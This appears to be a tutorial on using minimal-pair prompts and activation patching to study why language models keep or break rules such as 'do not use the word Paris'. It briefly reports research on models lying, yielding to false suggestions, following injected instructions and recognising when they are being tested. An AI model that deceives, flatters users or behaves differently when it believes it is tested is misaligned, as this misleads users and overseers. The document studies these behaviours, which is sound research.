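# Using prompts that differ in one instruction to find what makes a language model follow or break a rule

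## Minimal pairs and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. Prompts often contain instructions, and an instruction that limits how the model may answer is called a rule, such as "use one word", "write in lower case" or "leave out a certain name". Anyone can tell from the output whether the model kept the rule (compliance) or broke it (violation), but it is harder to tell how the model produced that output. To find out, researchers write a minimal pair, which is two prompts that are identical except for one small, chosen difference. They run the model on both prompts and compare the numbers it computes in producing each output.

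Here is such a pair:

> Answer with one word. What is the capital of France?

> Answer with one word. Do not use the word Paris. What is the capital of France?

A model answers "Paris" to the shorter prompt, but when given the longer one it sometimes gives another word and sometimes still answers "Paris". In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) found many examples of both outcomes using 2,500 similar pairs and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

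The two prompts differ by one sentence, so any difference inside the model must come from that sentence. If the two runs differ sharply in a few places and hardly at all elsewhere, those places are candidates for the parts that make the model follow the rule. But the longer prompt also mentions Paris once more, and that mention affects activations throughout the network whether or not the model acts on the prohibition. A part may therefore differ between the runs because it helps the model follow the rule, or only because it passes along information about the rule's words.

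### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers ranging in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

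This vector is where the residual stream begins. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to, and models of the size in most of these experiments have a few dozen layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one feed-forward block. Its whole effect on a position is an addition:

state after the layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

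*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds to it stays until a later layer removes it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and whatever each component added. A component is any part that one can study separately, such as a head, a feed-forward block or a single neuron inside that block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the score for each candidate next word splits up in the same way, into one contribution per component (setting aside some rescaling steps). So "this head pushes against Paris" means that the head's contribution to the score of "Paris" is negative.

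A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Only the attention heads move information between positions. A head working at position i gives every position j, up to and including i, a weight a(i,j). The weights sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at i:

output at i = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W, summed over all j ≤ i

Here x(j) is the state at position j, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. Other matrices produce the attention weights, so a head may put heavy weight on the word "Paris" in the rule but copy nothing that affects the answer.

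Because j ≤ i, no position can draw on a later one. In the France pair, the tokens of "Answer with one word." come before the rule, so their states are identical in both runs. All states from the inserted sentence onward may differ, including those of the question's tokens, which come between the rule and the answer. The states at "France" or the question mark may therefore carry information about the prohibition before the model replies. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes the general point that, when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, the model's information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. These include the last position, which can also attend to the text directly in every layer.

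At that last position, after the last layer, the model multiplies the state by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

where z(w) is the logit of token w. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. Only differences between logits matter. The odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" are exp(z(Paris) − z(Lyon)), so a rule that lowers the logit of "Paris" by 4 and leaves "Lyon" alone divides those odds by about 55, wherever they stood before.

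An activation is the list of numbers that any of these parts produces for one token during a run. Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, so most of the experiments use open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot access the weights of the strongest current systems, and results from small models may not carry over to those systems.

### Two ancestors

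Linguists used minimal pairs before language models existed. The two sentences in a pair differ in a single grammatical feature, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", so a speaker who accepts one and rejects the other must be reacting to that feature. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs from templates and checked whether a model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, the best of the models they tried, did so for 81.5% of the pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. They had to control length and vocabulary closely, since a longer sentence or a rarer word lowers the probability regardless of grammar. Templates make this control possible, but according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), they often produce implausible sentences with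 little structural variety.

BLiMP compares only outputs. Later work compared activations across such pairs, with mixed results. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, measured activation differences for 150,000 pairs in more than a hundred models. The differences matched narrow grammatical categories well but broad ones only weakly, so they do carry specific information. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched six models for internal features that detect a grammatical violation and mostly failed to find them. Switching off the candidate features often made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as expected of a violation detector, but it usually disturbed the grammatical sentences as well. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena passed all their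 tests, and only in GPT-2. A feature can therefore respond to the difference between two sentences and still belong to something much more general, which matters for studying rules too.

The other source of this approach is causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches make them take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the illness. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the drug's effect on the illness comes through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to a language model, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. That change is the total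 effect. To measure the indirect effect through a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it had taken under "man", and measured the ratio again. For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value under "nurse".

Models are much better suited to this kind of comparison than patients, because a researcher can run the same model on both prompts as often as necessary, while a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

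This method, called activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another and measures how the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for the places where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran the same sentence again with random noise on the vectors for "Space Needle", and then restored the original states one at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. They called the two runs "clean" and "corrupted", and many papers still use these labels when neither run has been corrupted. For two ordinary prompts, "source prompt" and "base prompt" are clearer terms. The researcher copies internal state from the source prompt's run into the base prompt's run.

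Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, apply the method to instructions. In one of their pairs, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and they differ only in which field's value the model is told to give.

### What "the mechanism" might mean

A minimal-pair comparison can show that a layer matters without showing what the layer does. Pola and Balasubramanian separate reading the content, reading the instruction, executing it and producing an answer. For rules that a model can also break, a slightly different division is more useful: reading the rule, retaining it, applying it, and resolving any conflict between the rule and whatever favors breaking it.

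Reading is the step in which the model turns the words "Do not use the word Paris" into an internal state that amounts to "Paris is off limits" and differs from the state for, say, "Be sure to use the word Paris". A model that fails at this step has misunderstood the prompt.

Holding means keeping that state available until the model needs it. A one-word answer requires very little holding, because the model needs the rule at the very next token. Banning a word throughout a long essay requires the model to hold the rule for much longer, but researchers usually test short answers, so holding has been studied little. *PRISM* (2026) addresses this with a task called instruction set retrieval. A second model receives activations that the first model produced while generating its answer, and must list the instructions the first model was given. The score counts how many of the true instructions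 the second model recovers and how many it invents.

A model may represent a rule without that representation changing the logits at the token where the rule applies. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports something close to this for unstated constraints, such as the fact that a trip to the car wash requires the car. Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to tell whether the constraint was in force. The probes were right 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then patched in a state from a prompt that stated the constraint. This moved the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B, which multiplies the odds by about 600, but by only −0.07 in GPT-OSS-20B. The paper concludes that GPT-OSS-20B has the information but does not route it to the decision. That is plausible,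 but the prompts with and without the constraint also differ in wording, so a probe may partly have learned the wording. A patch at one layer and one position can also fail because the information travels by another path.

The last part, settling, is needed because a rule usually forbids something the model would otherwise do. Rana calls the pull toward the forbidden word semantic pressure and the rule's push against it constraint pressure, and measures semantic pressure as the word's probability when the prompt contains no rule. A made-up example shows why settling should be treated as a separate part. Suppose a rule always lowers the logit of "Paris" by 4, and there is only one rival answer. If "Paris" started 3 ahead of the rival, it ends up 1 behind, and its probability falls from 95% to 27%. If it started 6 ahead, it is still 2 ahead, and its probability falls only from 99.8% to 88%.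 The model read, held and applied the rule identically in both cases, but it will usually follow the rule in the first and break it in the second. Studying only the parts that process the rule would not explain the difference.

### Comparing instructions and comparing outcomes

The France pair is an instruction contrast, which compares runs whose prompts contain different instructions, or a run with a rule and a run without one. This method is good for finding where the rule's content goes in the model. It cannot explain a violation by itself, because the rule's text is in the prompt whether or not the model follows it.

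Suppose a model answers a hundred questions, each with a forbidden word, and follows the rule in sixty and breaks it in forty. A researcher compares the runs with and without the rule and finds a large difference at layer 20 for all hundred questions. Layer 20 therefore responds to the rule, but it does so in both the failures and the successes, so this response cannot be what separates them. Pairs like those of Pola and Balasubramanian avoid this problem because they ask for something the model can simply do, and each instruction has its own right answer.

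Explaining a violation requires an outcome contrast, which compares runs that keep a rule with runs that break the same rule. The kept and broken runs normally come from different questions, and the rule tends to fail on the questions where the pressure to break it is strongest. In Rana's data, the forbidden word's average probability without the rule was 0.80 in the cases that later failed and 0.39 in the cases that succeeded, so a naive comparison would largely show that some answers are more obvious than others. Rana therefore compares cases with similar pressure. A stricter control is to sample the same prompt repeatedly until it yields both outcomes, as *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did for injected instructions. But the two runs are then the same computation until the first token of the answer is sampled, and they diverge only by chance.

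Comparing failures with successes is also partly circular, even after matching. A state that is about to produce "Paris" will differ from one that is about to produce "Lyon" under any prompt, and the difference will be largest in the last layers, right before the logits. Rana concedes that part of the gap between failures and successes follows from defining a failure as a case where the forbidden word came out. The way to make progress is to run every question with and without the rule, then sort the questions by outcome. If the kept and broken cases look alike without the rule and differ only with it, the difference has at least something to do with the rule, and it is then worth asking which component produces it.

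## How to build two prompts that differ in one rule

Comparing two runs can reveal only the parts of the model that respond to a difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, and comparing it with the same sentence in Italian finds the parts that deal with the language. Neither comparison finds a part that only registers that the answer should be a place, even if the model needs that part, because it does the same thing in both runs.

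Comparing a prompt that bans "Paris" with one that bans "London" can show where the model represents the forbidden word, but it may miss whatever makes bans work in general, because both prompts contain a ban.

### Four ways to vary a rule

The simplest choice is to delete the rule, as in the France pair and in the prompts that Rana used. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) does the same with "do not mention X", and inserts up to 1,024 tokens of other text before measuring how probable X is. Deletion measures the rule's total effect, which is what a user of the model cares about. But it removes the command, the negation and the mention of X, and shortens the prompt by several tokens, all at once.

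Comparing a prompt with no prompt can also hide what the rule says. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models with and without system prompts, the texts that developers place before a user's message, and measured how similar the activations stayed at each layer. Prompts that restricted the model and prompts that lifted all restrictions gave almost the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. The paper's conclusion that both kinds of prompt engage near-identical pathways is too strong, because similarity to a common baseline measures how far a prompt moves the activations but not in which direction, so two prompts with opposite effects can get the same score.

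A researcher can instead swap the rule for another of equal length. In one of Pola and Balasubramanian's tasks, the prompt contains the word "moonlight" and the selector "first" or "last", so the right answer is "m" or "t". A swap keeps almost everything constant, but comparing the two prompts doesn't reveal what the two instructions have in common.

Reversing the rule, from "Do not use the word Paris" to "Use the word Paris", seems to change only its polarity. However, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found that seemingly minor features of wording matter a great deal. They asked nine models for answers of an exact length and phrased the same requirement in four ways:

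| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The third wording contains no negation but does almost as badly as the fourth. In a set of eleven models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain request (50.1% against 49.5%). These are measurements of outputs, and counting words is a different task from avoiding a word, but they show that a difference between a rule and its reversal may come from sentence length or word order.

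The last option is neutral text. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses prompts that define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The definition favors "forest", while the ordinary meaning favors "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with "class" in both places, which removes the association with "hospital" but keeps the same two candidate answers. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by 8.0 with "doctor" and by 16.8 with "class". No word is entirely neutral, so Wang averages over several. The average over six neutral words was 16.6 here, which suggests that "class" was a fair choice.

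### Matching the prompts token by token

To patch activations position by position, a researcher needs two prompts whose positions match. Suppose that every word and full stop is one token. In the France pair, "Answer with one word." fills positions 1 to 5 of both prompts. Position 6 then holds "What" in the short prompt and "Do" in the long one, so copying the activation at position 6 from one prompt to the other would replace the state for one word with the state for a different word. A researcher can instead match "What" at position 6 with "What" at position 13, but the seven tokens of the rule, where the model first processes it, still have no counterpart in the short prompt.

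Rana therefore patches only the position where the answer begins. Garg and Beck (2026) faced the same limit in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models cope with damaged prompts. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but they patched pretrained models using only the replaced and scrambled prompts, because patching requires aligned tokens.

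Prompts with the same number of words can still differ in length for the model, because some words take up several tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which compares real drug names with partly or wholly invented ones, keeps a set of four prompts only if all four have the same number of tokens, both in the name and in the whole prompt. It also requires a measurable difference in the model's output between the real name and the wholly invented one. These filters left 168 sets. Such filtering makes patching results easier to interpret, but they then describe only the words that passed the filters.

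There are ways to keep prompts of unequal length:

- **Padding.** *Rift* (2026) compares prompts that lead a model to lie with shorter, honest ones. It adds repeated "Note:" tokens to the shorter prompt until the lengths match. The quantity of interest, a measure of how many directions the activations spread over, was 0.238 for lies and 0.160 for honest prompts. Padding raised the honest figure to 0.179, so length accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The paper attributes the rest to deception, but the lying prompts also contained role-play instructions, which padding does nothing about.
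- **Mapping by section.** *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches section markers such as "TASK" and "CONSTRAINT" in both prompts and interpolates between them. If a section is 8 tokens long in one prompt and 12 in the other, the token halfway through one goes to the token halfway through the other. The two tokens belong to the same section but may be quite different words.
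- **Matching by role.** A similar problem arises when researchers average over many pairs, because position 11 may hold the forbidden word in one pair and a comma in the next. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to compare only tokens with the same role in every example. For the Paris rule, these could be the forbidden word, the end of the rule, the end of the question and the position just before the answer.

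Researchers need to take particular care in choosing the token at which they read the activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares bare statements, which end in a period, with prompts that ask whether a statement is correct and end in "Answer:". Changing the colon to a period made little difference to the direction that separates true from false statements, but removing the word "Answer" returned it to nearly what it was for bare statements. A simple comparison of the two formats would have wrongly suggested that the question alone produced the effect.

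### The Paris rule against four alternatives

The table below is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. The starting prompt is "Answer with one word. Do not use the word Paris. What is the capital of France?" Each row replaces the middle sentence, and the columns show what changes.

| Replacement for "Do not use the word Paris." | Length | Mention of Paris | Negation | Required answer |
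|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Do not use the word London. | same | changes | same | changes |
| Use the word Paris. | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Here you see the word Paris. | same | same | changes | changes |

The required answer changes in every row, from anything except "Paris" to "Paris". Each row also changes at least one other thing, so no single pair isolates prohibition. The last row comes closest, and its sentence has "Paris" in the same position as the original, but it turns a command into a statement.

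Comparing all four rows reveals more about a component than any one row does. If a component responds only to the mention of Paris, its activity will differ from that on the starting prompt in only the first two rows. If it responds to negation, whatever the forbidden word is, its activity will differ in every row except the London one. If it responds specifically to Paris being forbidden, its activity will differ in all four rows, but so will the activity of a component that merely prepares a different answer.

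Changing the question separates these last two possibilities. If the prompt asks for the capital of Spain, the answer is "Madrid" whether the middle sentence bans Paris or only mentions it. A component that registers the ban should still differ between those prompts, while one that prepares the answer should not. Let a(ban, France) be a component's activation when the prompt bans Paris and asks about France, and let "mention" stand for the last row's sentence. Then:

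effect of a ban that matters = [a(ban, France) − a(mention, France)] − [a(ban, Spain) − a(mention, Spain)]

The second bracket measures how the component reacts to a ban that has no bearing on the answer. That reaction mostly reflects reading and holding the rule. Subtracting it leaves the additional reaction when the ban blocks the answer the model would otherwise give. This remainder still combines applying the rule with preparing another word, so a further control is needed, a prompt that leads to the same other word without any ban.

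Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used a set much like this one in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. Each prompt begins with a request such as "Describe an arctic environment." It either ends there or adds one of four instructions: "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear", a ban that describes the bear without naming it, or a ban on flowers. Across 17 concepts and 136 contexts, this made 680 prompts. The researchers trained probes to detect each concept in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In an early layer, with activations averaged over the whole prompt, the average probe score was 0.16 with no added instruction, 0.79 with the ban that names the concept, and 0.76 with the instruction to include it. Most of the increase therefore comes from bringing up the concept at all, but a researcher with only the first two conditions might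 attribute it to the ban. The ban that only described the concept gave 0.66, so the probe was not just detecting the concept's name.

### From exploring to confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow variations of a prompt for exploratory work, when researchers do not yet know which components matter. It is easier to tell what information a component responds to when less changes between the prompts. Their example is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" helps find where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes who receives the milk without introducing a new name.

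They recommend wide variations for confirming a finding. By that stage, the researcher has a proposed circuit, a set of components and connections that should reproduce most of the behavior. To test it, the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with activations from very different prompts and checks whether the behavior persists. For the Paris rule, those prompts should vary the forbidden word, the question and the wording of the ban together. A circuit found by swapping "Paris" for "London" could easily fail this test, because both prompts in that swap contained a ban. Even a successful test only covers the kinds of prompts used in it.

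Pola and Balasubramanian's prompts are a good example of a narrow design. Each contains content, an instruction and a format directive such as "Final answer only: one word". The prompts in a pair differ only in a short span of the instruction, which has the same number of tokens in both. The content contains everything the model needs, so the answer doesn't depend on factual knowledge. Pola and Balasubramanian also built two-step versions, in which the model has to look up a value and then give its first letter. In these, "color" leads to "indigo" and then "i", while "animal" leads to "camel" and then "c".

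Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, keep the query the same and change the whole instruction. For example, one prompt asks for an adjective's comparative form and the other asks for its antonym. The researchers take the state at the instruction's last token and insert it at a filler token in front of the bare query. The instructions can differ in length because this method does not patch position by position. The researchers also wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction to check that the states reflect the task and not one particular wording. They acknowledge that two tasks that seem different to people may not be different to the model.

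They also check that the model can do the tasks, since a model that cannot form an antonym may have no useful representation of the request. They count exact answers and, separately, answers of the right type, because a model that names the wrong color has still understood that it should name a color. For most models and tasks, over half of the answers were of the right type. This shows that the instruction had some effect, but the averages could still include many failures.

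Checking rules is harder, because dropping every prompt on which the model breaks the rule would remove the violations that researchers want to explain. It is better to check separately that the model gives the expected answer without the rule and that it can follow the same kind of rule on easier questions. Rana comes close to the first check by having another model answer each question without seeing the intended target, and keeping the question only if the answer matches the target. Another problem with the France question is that no other one-word answer is really correct. "Name a city in France" would be better, because a model that knows "Lyon" can follow the rule and still answer correctly.

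### Differences nobody intended

Even carefully written pairs tend to differ in more than the rule. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) name length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as accidental differences. They compute a difference direction by subtracting the average activation in one group of runs from the average in another, so any of these differences can end up in the direction. Their prompts ask the model to guess a word from clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". They discard a pair if the clues give away the answer or if the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens, among other reasons. About 130 of every 500 pairs remain. One filter requires that a simple classifier can tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. This ensures that the groups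 differ, but the classifier could be using an accidental difference.

Statistical checks for prompt length are common but often weak. Usama and Chang report that persona prompts substantially changed about half of the layers, while safety prompts of similar length changed only 7%, which is good evidence that length alone does not explain their results. They also report no significant correlation between length and effect (0.40, p = 0.505), but this means very little because it seems to rest on only five categories of prompt.

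Vocabulary and answer format are easier to control. Rana rejects any question that contains the forbidden word, so the word appears only in the rule. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the same list of permitted answers in both prompts of a pair, for example "France or Spain or UK or Italy or Egypt or unknown". If the rule banned "Paris", a list like this would put "Paris" in both prompts, so its mention in the rule would be a smaller difference between them.

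The wording itself can still affect the result, so it helps to test several templates. Wang's study of redefined words used four, presenting the definition as a game rule, a glossary entry, a technical convention or a definition for one passage. The average interference from the ordinary meaning, measured as a difference in log-probability, was positive with all four templates, but its size varied from 1.75 to 3.15.

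*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how strongly framing can affect directions that are supposed to capture whether a model recognizes a test. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and wrapped the same task text in each. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gave 36 directions per model. Directions built from the same two framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Directions built from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37. Changing one framing reversed the apparent relation between model size and test recognition in four models, from a correlation of 0.94 to one of −0.82. Noël estimates that adding test items without limit would raise the reliability of comparisons between models only to about 0.02 on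 a scale from 0 to 1, while adding framings without limit would raise it to 0.54. A study that tests a ban with a thousand questions but only one wording may therefore measure the effect of that wording very precisely without showing whether other wordings of the ban have the same effect.

Crossing the framings, as Noël did, is called a factorial design, in which the researcher varies two or more features independently and tests every combination. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests whether models abandon correct answers when a follow-up message suggests a false one. One version of the message presents the false answer as correct, while another says that a previous answer suggested it and asks the model to check. These versions differ in more than one way, so the paper does not attribute the difference in results to assertion alone. It therefore adds a two-by-two factorial design with the same false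 answers and repeats it in three families of wording. Another condition names the false answer but tells the model not to rely on it, which helps separate the effect of mentioning an answer from the effect of endorsing it.

The other remedy is a control span, a stretch of text that is identical in both prompts. If patching this span changes the answer as much as patching the instruction does, the instruction's content cannot be the reason. The control span should come after the instruction, where the same words can have different states. Pola and Balasubramanian patched words from the content and found that the answer never changed, but in their examples the content comes before the instruction, so its states are the same in both runs and patching replaces them with themselves. This tests whether the code works, but not what happens when a patch changes a state.

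Wang's prompts contain such a word. "Forest" appears in both versions of the definition, but it follows "doctor" in one and "class" in the other, so its state can differ. In similar prompts that redefine a word as its opposite, Wang patched the states of the defined word, the corresponding middle word, and the later repetition of the defined word. This almost completely restored the answer's lost advantage. As a control, Wang replaced the middle word's state with one from an unrelated item and left the other two patches as they were. This restored less of the advantage in every case, so the original patch had worked partly because of what the middle word's state contained.

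## Activation patching: moving internal state from one prompt to the other

Activation patching tests whether a difference between two runs' internal activations affects the model's answer. Suppose one prompt says "Do not use the word London", another says "Do not use the word Paris", and both then ask for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" to the first prompt and, if it follows the rule, something like "Lyon" to the second. If copying one activation from the London run into the Paris run makes the model answer "Paris" again, that activation affects whether the model follows the rule.

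### The procedure

*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the basic experiment as three runs of the model. With the London ban as the source prompt and the Paris ban as the base prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the base prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the new output.
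4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position of interest.

Pola and Balasubramanian write step 3 as a formula. Let h(i, ℓ) be the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, and let M be the set of positions to replace. Then:

h_patched(i, ℓ) = h_source(i, ℓ) if i is in M, and h_base(i, ℓ) otherwise

All later layers compute from this mixture, so a patch at one position can also change the positions after it.

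To compare patches, researchers need a common scale. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon". The recovered fraction measures how far a patch moves D from its value in the base run toward its value in the source run:

recovered fraction = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

In an invented example, D is +4 in the source run and −3 in the base run, a distance of 7. Patching the position of the forbidden word after an early layer raises D to +3.3, a recovered fraction of 6.3 / 7 = 0.9. Patching the same position after a late layer raises D only to −2.9, a recovered fraction of 0.1 / 7, or about 0.01. The early patch changes D almost as much as rewriting the prompt does. The late patch has little effect because other positions already carry the ban on "Paris", and the model no longer depends on the position of the word itself for that information.

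The fraction can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ. If D is +0.1 in the source run and −0.1 in the base run, a patch that raises D to +0.5 gives a recovery of 300%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same problem in a closely related score for whole circuits. The worst scores tend to come from prompts on which the model's behavior changes little. A rule that the model only partly follows will produce many such prompts.

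### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose we want to explain why the model leaves out "Paris". Copying a state from the Paris-ban run into the London-ban run tests whether that state is sufficient to cause the omission. Copying in the other direction tests whether the state it replaces is necessary. Papers that label the runs clean and corrupted call the first direction denoising and the second noising.

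Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching in the two directions can give very different results. In this invented example, two components each push against "Paris" by the same amount when the prompt bans it.

| | Each push lowers D by | One push copied into the London-ban run | One push removed from the Paris-ban run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pushes needed | 3 | +4 → +1, still "Paris" | −2 → +1, "Paris" returns |
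| Either push enough | 5 | +4 → −1, "Paris" disappears | −6 → −1, still no "Paris" |

If we look only at the model's answer, the sufficiency test misses both components in the top row, and the necessity test misses both in the bottom row. D changes by the same amount in both directions only because the components' effects on it add up in this example. If one component had no effect without the other, as when a later head uses an earlier head's output, the two tests would give different results even when measured by D.

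*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a real example, in a transformer that researchers trained on a copying task. When they disabled the second layer's attention, the model could still do one version of the task. When they instead damaged the model's input and restored only what this attention reads, accuracy recovered completely. The model can use the second layer's attention to do the task but doesn't need it, because the first layer has already written the answer into the residual stream.

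Models may also compensate for a disabled component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. Disabling a head that lowers the logit of "Paris" by 3 could then raise that logit by only 0.9. Sufficiency tests have a different weakness. The state copied from layer 20 already includes the results of the first 19 layers of the source run, so a successful test shows that this state can produce the behavior, but not how the model computed the state.

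### Logit difference, probability and flip rate

Which components seem important can depend on the measure. In the next invented example, a patch always raises D by 2, and "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only possible answers.

| D before and after | Probability of "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| −6 → −4 | 0.2% → 1.8% | stays "Lyon" |
| −1 → +1 | 27% → 73% | flips to "Paris" |
| +3 → +5 | 95% → 99% | stays "Paris" |

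The patch has the same effect in each row, but only the logit difference shows this. Probability greatly exaggerates the effect in the middle row. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes to that of the source, counts only the middle row.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that the choice of metric can change which attention heads count as important. One test ran GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, where the right answer is "Mary". In the base prompt, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that "Mary" was no longer the right answer and its average probability was only 3%. Patching a head known to push against the right name lowered that probability by 2.2 percentage points. This was most of the possible drop, but it fell short of their threshold for an important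 head. The same head passed when they used the logit difference instead.

The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to be. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching the last token of a subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of patching its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They recommend logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda.

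The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that only disrupts the computation tends to make all answers equally likely, which brings D close to 0. In the example where D should go from −3 to +4, the recovered fraction would then be 3 / 7, or 43%, even though the patch moved no information about the rule. Looking at the two logits separately therefore helps. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, study rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". As another safeguard, they count a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together still have at least 30% of the probability.

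The flip rate is less useful for finding components that each contribute a little, but it is the closest to measuring whether the model keeps the rule, which is what a user cares about. It can also be extended to long answers, where the logits of two words reveal little. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that single-token measures are often too narrow to show whether a model has formed and sustained a state that makes it follow an instruction.

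In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) measured compliance over the whole answer. Qwen3 models can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly, and on some prompts they follow the rule in one mode and break it in the other. Senthil Kumar copied activations from the run that followed the rule into the run that broke it, one layer and one type of component at a time. The patches applied only while the model processed the prompt. The model then wrote a new answer, and a program checked whether that answer followed the rule.

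For rules about exact form, such as "no commas", at least one patch restored compliance in 52% of 156 cases. For rules that require planning, such as a certain number of words, at least one did so in 31% of 59 cases. The tests used actual rules and full answers, in models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. However, patching only the prompt cannot reveal anything the model computes while writing its answer.

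### From layers to single connections

Patching the residual stream is a good start because it requires few runs, but it doesn't show which component is responsible. As Senthil Kumar notes, replacing the whole stream at a layer brings in that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs along with everything earlier layers passed on. The next step is to patch the output of one attention head or one feed-forward block and leave the rest of the stream alone.

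A finer method, path patching, changes only what one component receives from another. Suppose head A affects the answer directly, and a later head B receives A's output and strengthens the effect. Patching A changes both routes. With path patching, a researcher can change what A contributes to the final logits while B still receives A's old output, or the reverse. The researcher can then tell whether A acts directly, through B, or both.

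The number of connections grows quickly with model size. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 in GPT-2 small. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports over 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B, with each attention head split into four parts. Testing each connection in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs would take more than 32 million runs.

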